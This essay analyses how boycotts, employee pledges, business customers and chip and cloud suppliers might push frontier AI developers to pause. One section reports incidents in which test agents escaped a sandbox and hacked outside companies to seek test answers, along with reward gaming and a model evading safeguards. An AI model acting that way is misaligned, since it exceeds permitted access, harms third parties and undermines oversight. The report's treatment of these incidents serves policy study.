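On 9 September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, called for a boycott that would avoid this problem. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he urged the public to refuse generative AI from every developer. The immediate prompt was a post in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus thinks extinction unlikely and worries more about catastrophes such as AI-generated pathogens or attacks on critical infrastructure.

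Unlike QuitGPT, Marcus asked for a pause. He said developers should stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", his term for systems that people cannot trust to follow instructions. He said the boycott could end once the labs had fixed this problem. He answered the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it was time to make a deal with China.

No frontier developer would profit from a boycott like Marcus's, but people who join it must give up far more than McDonald's customers, who could go on eating chicken. They lose a useful tool, and they cannot avoid AI completely because, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out, it also runs inside search engines, email, banking and maps. Most chatbot users also have no subscription to cancel. OpenAI earns advertising revenue from free users, but at the end of August this was running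 at about $1 billion a year, a small part of its income.

The demand is also vague. Nobody could say when AI had become trustworthy enough to end the boycott, whereas a trader could tell whether a field was forest in July 2006. Marcus seems to have doubts too, since he calls a boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort" if the government fails to act.

OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). There is little reason to credit Marcus, since half of the company's revenue came from businesses and competition from Anthropic and Google is a likelier cause.

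### What a business could demand

Businesses could press AI developers harder than consumers can, because they spend more and can put conditions in their contracts. The closest equivalent to McDonald's would be a well-known company that buys a lot of AI but doesn't develop it, perhaps a bank, a retailer or an airline. Campaigners could embarrass the company in front of its customers, and it could then press its AI suppliers.

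A customer might ask a developer to admit outside evaluators, report accidents, or promise to join a coordinated pause if its main rivals did. These requests would not burden the customer much, since it could keep using the newest models in the meantime. A bolder customer could refuse to use the newest models at all.

The soy pact's cutoff date suggests how that might work. Suppose an airline adopts this rule: "We will not buy access to any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train if its developer trained it after 1 January 2027." PauseAI uses the same number in its own demand. Nothing would change on the first day, because every model on sale would have been trained before the cutoff. The rule would start to matter when the developer replaced those models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models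 that are six months old or less. If that pattern held, by the middle of 2027 the airline would be refusing most of what Anthropic's other customers were buying.

The rule is weak in this form because the airline keeps paying for the old model, and the developer can spend that money on training a new one for everyone else. The soy traders closed a similar gap by refusing a rule-breaker's whole soy harvest. The airline could likewise drop a developer completely if it trained any model over the limit. That would also cover models a developer trains and keeps for its own use, provided the airline found out about them.

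Suppose the businesses behind a tenth of Anthropic's enterprise revenue adopt this stricter version, and Anthropic trains a new model anyway. Enterprise customers provide 80 percent of its revenue, so it would lose 8 percent. At its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would make that up in less than three weeks. If that share were nine-tenths, matching the soy traders' share of the Amazon crop, Anthropic would lose 72 percent of its revenue. It could hardly ignore that loss, because it would still have to pay its computing bills. So the rule could work, but only if nearly all business customers adopted it.

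The wording would also need care, because developers keep changing a model with reinforcement learning after pretraining and could present a much more capable system as an update to an old one. Software companies also build other firms' models into their products. An airline that had dropped a developer might still be using that developer's latest model through its accounting software, much as slaughterhouses bought cattle born on ranches they never checked.

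### Who would sign up

The airline's costs would start at nothing and then grow as its competitors moved to better models. How fast they grew would depend on what it used AI for. A year-old model may be good enough for answering passengers' questions about baggage. Some businesses are already looking for cheaper alternatives. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models "are as good without the price tag". Azhar's figure seems to point the other way, since customers evidently move to new models quickly. But some may move only because the new model is there and the price is acceptable, and they might manage perfectly well without it. (The developer could also stop offering the old model, which would leave the airline with nothing it was allowed to buy.)

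A software company that uses AI to write code would find the rule much more expensive, and coding is one of the main things businesses buy Claude for. The companies most likely to sign are therefore those with a reputation to protect and modest AI needs, and losing their business would hurt developers least. McDonald's also bought very little soy, but it could put Cargill's chicken business at risk. An airline has no similar leverage over Anthropic, and the companies that do are mostly Anthropic's suppliers.

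No large company seems to have made slower development a condition of buying AI. Nordqvist notes that businesses choosing an AI product have to consider security and administrative controls, but those protect the buyer, while a pause would benefit everyone. The pushback that Axios describes is about cost. It may reduce frontier developers' revenue, but a company that switches to save money isn't asking developers to stop training, and it can switch back when prices fall.

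The clearest case of a customer trying to change a developer's safety policy is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. The Pentagon failed to change Anthropic's policy, but it had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Its $200 million contract was worth only slightly more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for half a year. A business that demanded a pause would find it much harder to switch developers, because it would need a frontier developer that had agreed to pause.

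## What has made AI developers pause or slow down so far?

No customer has yet made a frontier developer stop training, but developers have halted or slowed parts of their work several times, mostly in 2026. If outside pressure caused this, campaigners could hope to repeat it, but they have less reason to hope if the companies were only fixing faults in their own models.

### Face recognition in 2020

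The clearest success for campaigners concerned a single use of AI. From 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned against Amazon's sale of its face recognition software, Rekognition, to police. In one ACLU test, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrest photographs. Researchers found that several companies' systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Some Amazon staff and shareholders also objected, but the company kept selling the software to police.

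In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. Within four days in June, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. Amazon later extended its halt indefinitely.

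Two years of campaigning had not made the companies stop selling facial recognition to police, but it meant they already knew what to stop when the protests came. Stopping also cost them little revenue, since Microsoft said it had no American police customers for the technology and police were a tiny market for Amazon. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to police, so the restriction had gaps, as it did in cattle.

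### Promises to pause

The March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause did not follow a comparable shock. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists the leading researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the letter's supporters, but the heads of the leading developers did not sign. Elon Musk did, although he was setting up a new developer, xAI. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter for having too little technical detail.

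That same May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but called for no restrictions. Experts were more willing to support a pause if it depended on evidence of danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought a lab should pause in that case.

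In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, made a joint commitment at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below a certain level. But unlike the soy traders, who had one rule and a shared blacklist, each AI company chose its own level, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise.

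In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the revised policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe", according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Cargill reportedly had a similar worry in the Cerrado.

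In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did too. Because this pledge would not bind a company until its rivals agreed, the company's head could no longer cite competition as a reason to refuse. Neither company made the pledge during the strikes. Protesters repeated the demand in 2026, and by June Hassabis had expressed openness to a pause that applied to everyone, according to the website *What's Happening Now*.

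Anthropic went further on 4 June 2026, when it published *When AI builds itself*, by two members of the Anthropic Institute, its in-house research group on AI's effects on society. The article warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, and said that the option of a global pause would be good to have. If developers could check whether others had really stopped, it said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the others at or near the frontier did so too. Several newspapers misreported the article as a call for a global pause.

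The conditions are demanding because several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic's wording, "We expect that we would", is weaker than "we will", and the company could satisfy it by slowing down a little. The statement is still fairly close to what the hunger strikers wanted, but nothing suggests that they caused it. Anthropic itself pointed to its research on how much of its own work AI was doing.

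How much such an offer is worth depends on what the companies really want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. If that is right, a developer would make the promise, wait for its rivals to stop and quietly continue. But if each developer would rather stop than race on, as long as the others stop, game theorists would call this an assurance game. Nobody wants to cheat, but nobody will go first without some confidence that the rest will follow, so a set of conditional pledges could be enough to start a pause. Anthropic seems unsure which situation it is in, since it makes the offer but also warns that the incentive to defect quietly would be "enormous".

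### What the companies stopped in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the test answers.

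The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests. An outside company had mistakenly left an internet connection open. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where researchers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

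OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe what each company halted. The table also includes two later delays reported in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or slowed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
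| February | Anthropic | Threw away three days of training on one model | The model had learned to game its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| July | OpenAI | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Hugging Face breach |
| July | Anthropic | Stopped all cybersecurity tests | Signs that models had reached the internet |
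| July to August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks | The July incidents |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | Hugging Face breach and the hacking ability of Astra, a coming model |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet |
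| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model until at least January | None in particular, only a higher standard of safety |

Reinforcement learning comes up so often because both companies suspect it caused the trouble. If a training task has a loophole, the model can score well by cheating, and training then makes cheating more likely. Anthropic tested this effect by training a model on 80 real tasks that had such loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as serious.

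So most of these halts were partly for repairs. A developer that finds loopholes in its training tasks has good commercial reasons to stop and fix them, since customers don't want a model that cheats. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of its tasks, and it put those tasks back into use after fixing them. No campaigner could have asked for that freeze, because only the company could see the faults. Campaigners for a pause want developers to hold back a model even when the training is going well, and nothing in the table before November clearly fits that description.

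The closest example to a pause so far is OpenAI's slowdown over its model Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required this. OpenAI's written commitment therefore had some effect, although Anthropic had given up its own six months earlier. The slowdown was short. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* (Mink) reports that OpenAI had launched Astra by early September, with confident claims about its safety.

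### Did the employees' letter cause the pauses?

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. A copy of the signature list made that day by akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous. When the pauses became public, the commentator Roon, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story".

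The first halts came too early to be a response to the open letter. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the breach. thezvi mentions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written the day after the letter appeared, that Altman had already spoken on a podcast of a partial halt. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. The letter could have made later pauses longer or more public, and Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning may have begun after it.

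The letter also made no demands of the companies, because its request was to the US government. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". thezvi replied that so many senior people signed because the wording was mild.

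The employees also weren't clearly at odds with their employers. Dario Amodei signed the letter, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. A comparable case would be Cargill's chief executive signing a Greenpeace petition that asked Brazil to look into protecting forests. Outside campaigners from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, but they were working with the companies' leaders more than against them.

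There is some evidence of a less public kind of staff pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its heads of safety systems and ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its AI safety teams. Freedman was not an insider, and Axios does not report why any of the four left. Still, a company losing safety staff after a serious accident would plausibly worry about losing more.

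The incidents explain the summer's pauses best. Both companies gave them as the reason, the timing fits, and the measures addressed the faults the incidents had exposed. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and called it the first he had felt "viscerally", though OpenAI said its new measures were "not simply a reaction" to it but part of a wider tightening as models became more capable. As in 2020, a shock led companies to act after argument had failed to. Staff concern probably made it easier for the leaders to act.

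Campaigns can't easily rely on incidents, because nobody can schedule them and their effects fade. Anthropic, for example, had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. In an interview for *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, said that such a strategy "cannot be improvised during a crisis". A campaign could prepare the terms in advance, as the civil liberties groups had done before 2020, and press for them after the next incident.

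### Regulation and publicity

By September the companies were under more political pressure. In August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer had cited the incidents in a call for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*). On 3 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The midterm elections were less than two months away.

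On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at ten in the morning. An hour later Musk, whose company had been absent from the employees' letter, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed in the early afternoon, and in the evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk had now endorsed the idea, but none of the four had agreed a limit or a date with the others.

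Fear of regulation explains that Saturday's statements in September better than it explains the summer's pauses. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The first pauses came before most of the political pressure and dealt with technical faults that no politician had mentioned. The September statements set out general principles, came from all the companies at once and appeared just as legislators were deciding what to do. Statements prompted by fear of regulation may still have been sincere, and that fear could help a campaign. Amazon and Microsoft also asked Congress for rules in 2020 when they stopped selling facial recognition to the police.

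Sceptics think the companies are mostly advertising. Anthropic made its conditional offer days after filing confidentially to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also points out the timing. A company that says its product may soon be able to build its own successor is also telling people that the product is extremely good. Giansiracusa didn't think Anthropic's offer was "a genuine call to slow down".

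David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, makes a more specific charge of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that hurt your rivals more than you. Slower development would benefit the companies already at the frontier, especially if newcomers had to obey the same limits. On the evening of the September statements, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic rejects the charge.

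The test was fair, and the companies have partly passed it. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month. Altman also said the company had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, although Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

OpenAI wrote that its summer measures had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability and stopped developing most new features. These figures come from the companies themselves, and much of the effort would have protected their business anyway. But it was probably not all publicity, particularly since Anthropic finished most of its spring measures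 before announcing them.

Some of the restraint may have been good for business. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news could have moved the price, but investors evidently did not panic. If a reputation for caution attracts investors and staff, a campaign can use that, much as Greenpeace used the McDonald's brand. But a company can earn that reputation with a short delay that it designs itself.

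Of the possible causes of the 2026 pauses, outside campaigns have the least evidence behind them. No company credited the hunger strikers or the 2023 letter, and no halt in the table matches a campaigner's demand. Campaigns may have influenced the companies more slowly. The companies ignored the idea that rivals should stop together in 2023, but by 2026 Anthropic was proposing it, and many of the people now running AI companies had spent years hearing it.

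### Staff in place of the exposed brand

AI developers can lose many subscribers and hardly notice, but they compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, who might be able to press them as McDonald's pressed Cargill. Staff have used this power before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. (They were defending the company's leader and its growth, so it's less clear that as many would threaten to leave for the sake of a pause.)

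Amodei describes a milder version of the same pressure. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is believable. It would work better for practices that rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a safety report, than for stopping training.

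Resignations have the same weakness as QuitGPT, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic in protest takes valuable skills to another frontier developer. A researcher who leaves the industry no longer helps any developer build its next model, but gives up a salary and a say in the company's decisions, and a colleague takes over the work.

Under a 2026 proposal, researchers would pledge to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier developer made the same pledge. Suppose the organisers set the threshold at a quarter of the research staff at each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An OpenAI researcher who signed would carry on working as before until all five companies reached the threshold, even if OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached it. Everyone who had signed would then stop at once. They could take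 leave, walk out, or keep working, but only on safety.

The proposal applies the hunger strikers' idea to employees instead of chief executives. It protects researchers from stopping alone and makes it harder for one company to gain from another's walkout. Organisers would first survey researchers on what terms they might accept. They would then publish the number of pledges at each company, without naming the companies, so that signatories could see how close they were to the threshold. Even a pledge that never took effect would show how many researchers were prepared to risk something, which a letter to the government does not.

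Judging by the existing letter, a quarter would be hard to reach. On the evening the letter came out, 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab, according to a count that thezvi quotes. The figures include people who do no research, and more people signed later. But those employees were supporting a request that their own bosses had endorsed, whereas they could lose their jobs for walking out. Foreign staff on American work visas might have only 60 days to find another employer. Many employees also own shares in the companies they would be holding back. The original proposal included researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek, who could face trouble with the Chinese state as well. The organisers would also have to confirm where signatories work without revealing their names to their employers.

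Staff may also be losing their leverage. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems in May 2026. If progress depends mostly on computing power, or if AI can do the researchers' work, a walkout might not delay a company much. Anthropic still sees people as better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. That gives a few senior researchers a lot of power, and several of them signed the July letter. But Anthropic also reports that its models are improving at these judgements, so if a pledge takes years to organise, companies could have stopped depending on its signatories by the time it is ready.

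## Could cloud and chip companies do what the soy traders did?

If AI takes over more of the research, developers will depend less on their staff and more on compute. A few companies supply that compute, and a campaign could ask them to stop selling to any developer that broke a pause, much as the soy traders stopped buying from farmers who planted on newly cleared forest. Suppliers could certainly hurt a developer this way, but they have much less reason to refuse business than the traders had.

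### A few firms at every layer

The table shows the largest firms at each layer of the supply chain. The figures come mainly from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for developers, Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) for cloud providers, 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026) for chip manufacture, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) for memory.

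| Layer | Largest firms | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, xAI 10% | Compute that these five were using in December 2025 |
| Cloud providers | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | World spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 |
| AI chip designers | Nvidia, at most about 80% | AI computing power sold since 2022 |
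| Chip manufacturers | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Revenue from making chips for other firms, second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 (rounded) |
| Lithography machines | ASML 100% | Machines that print the most advanced chips |

Judging only by the number of companies, AI is at least as concentrated as Amazon soy, where the pact's members handled about 90 percent of the crop. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. TSMC's overall chipmaking share includes chips for phones and cars, so its share of advanced AI chips is almost certainly higher.

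Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's fame suggests. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that runs on TPUs, which Google designs itself. TPUs held by Google therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world's total, so Nvidia's share cannot be much above 80 percent. Amazon also has its own chips, called Trainium. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and has spent years building software that moves work between them, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If Nvidia refused to supply Anthropic, Anthropic could still use the other chips, though TSMC makes most of those too.

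A developer that one cloud company dropped would probably find another, at least for part of the compute it needed. The three largest providers take 61 percent of cloud spending, well short of the soy traders' share, and newcomers are growing fast. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, already has 3 percent of the market. Between May and October it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

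China has its own suppliers at several layers of the supply chain. In 2025, local firms sold 41 percent of the AI chips in China and Nvidia sold 55 percent, down from a claimed 95 percent before American sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. SMIC, in the table above, is Chinese. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory chips, had 9 percent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (2026).

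After the American government cut off China's access to the best chips, Chinese buyers turned to local ones, with encouragement from their own government. A refusal by private companies would give developers the same reason to look for substitutes, some of which Google and Amazon already make.

### What refusal would cost the suppliers

Soy traders could refuse to buy from a farm that had cleared forest without selling any less soy. Their contracts specified the oil and moisture content of the beans but not which farm grew them, so traders could fill a ship with soy from any origin, as zu Ermgassen and colleagues explain. A chip company, however, loses a sale when it turns away a customer, unless someone else wants the chips.

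Nvidia has a great deal to lose. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres supplied about 93 percent of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The Amazon, by contrast, supplied only a small part of Brazil's soy. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75 percent in its next financial year. To meet that demand, it has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A sudden fall in orders could therefore leave it paying for parts it did not need.

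These figures may overstate the cost of refusal. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Other companies use it to recommend videos, choose advertisements or run existing models, and a pause in training would not stop these uses.

Chips are also scarce. TSMC's most advanced factories are running at full capacity, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has become more open about the bargaining power this gives it. Memory buyers now worry more about getting any supply than about the price, and most of the big new factories will not open until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). While the shortage lasts, Nvidia could refuse to supply one developer and sell the same chips to another customer, much as Cargill could turn to soy from old fields.

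This works best when a supplier is punishing one rule-breaker. An industry-wide pause would free up a lot of chips at once, and some other buyers may be ordering chips only because they expect better models to run on them. Investors seem to think so. On 14 September, the first trading day after the heads of four developers endorsed a slower pace, three Chinese makers of optical parts for data centres lost nearly 100 billion yuan in market value, 第一财经 reported, although nobody had cancelled an order.

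Refusing to supply AI developers may also become more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share of the total within a few years. Suppliers would then have fewer other customers to sell to. Cargill similarly faced the prospect of rising costs in the Cerrado.

### What the cloud contracts say

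Cloud companies have signed contracts that last longer than any pause now under discussion. Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Spread evenly, that comes to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. Each company could survive losing these payments, though it would rather keep them, since they equal about 13 percent of Google's cloud revenue, 6 percent of Amazon's and 5 percent of Microsoft's at third-quarter 2026 rates.

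Under the contracts, the cloud companies would lose much less money if the developer paused than if they refused to supply it. If Anthropic stopped training and used less compute than it had promised to buy, it would still owe Google and Amazon the difference. But the money falls due only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so Amazon would give up the payments if it refused to deliver. It might also lose Anthropic as a customer, because an unjustified refusal would probably count as a serious breach, and Anthropic can cancel if Amazon doesn't fix such a breach.

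Cloud companies usually reserve the right to suspend a customer who breaks their rules on acceptable use. They could add a rule about pauses to future contracts or try to amend existing ones. Anthropic has little reason to accept such a rule if it alone had to, but it might if its rivals' suppliers imposed the same one.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Like the soy traders, AI suppliers help finance the producers they deal with. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested heavily in Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, could provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to Forlini. In 2025 Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, GamesBeat reported at the time.

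In principle, a supplier pact could cover this money as the soy pact covered loans. But the investors could not simply vote for a pause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares without votes. The stakes also give the suppliers more reason to want Anthropic to grow, since they gain from its share price as well as its orders.

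Google's position is the most awkward because it is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner, customer and competitor. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google cut off Anthropic for breaking a pause, it would free up chips that Google DeepMind could use. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to doubt Google's motives, even if Google were acting in good faith. SpaceX has the same conflict of interest, since it rents chips to Anthropic while training its own models.

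Soy had some of this overlap too, since Amaggi, one of the large Brazilian traders, also grows soy. But the traders shared one blacklist, which they ran with environmental groups. A pact among AI suppliers would need something similar, because a cloud company should not decide on its own whether a competitor has broken the rules. The pact would also have to apply to the suppliers' own laboratories.

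### What each refusal would do

Suppose the five American developers agree to pause large training runs, and their suppliers agree not to serve anyone who carries on. The effect of a supplier's refusal would depend on who broke the agreement.

If OpenAI did, Nvidia could stop selling chips for its use, but it could not take back the chips already running in data centres. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit of measurement. One million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's. So OpenAI could keep training, and stopping sales would mainly keep its compute from growing.

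Ending the supply of new chips would matter a lot over a year. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. If its supply of new chips had ended in December 2024, it would have finished 2025 with less than a quarter of the compute it actually had. This would be closer to pacing than to a pause. It would also work only if Nvidia could control what its customers did. OpenAI rents its chips, so a cloud company could give it machines that other businesses had been using. Nvidia would have to make the cloud companies promise not to, which is hard when four or five customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes. Slaughterhouses had a comparable problem with ranches they did not buy from directly.

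Cloud companies could act much faster. OpenAI owns very little hardware and rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If all three cut off OpenAI, it would lose most of its ability to train models and run ChatGPT within hours. A threat to do this is hard to believe because the cutoff would interrupt work at thousands of businesses, many of which are also Microsoft's customers, whereas shoppers never noticed when a trader rejected one farm's soy.

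A milder refusal would be more credible. The cloud companies could decline to provide more capacity, or take back only the machines used for research and training, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. For the second option, they would need to know what each group of chips was doing.

A pact among cloud companies alone would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but barely affect their three main American rivals, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which were using just over half of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. Meta mostly uses its own data centres, so cloud companies could do little if it broke the agreement, though it would still need new chips from Nvidia. xAI is in much the same position. Google would be even harder to stop because it has its own data centres and designs its own chips.

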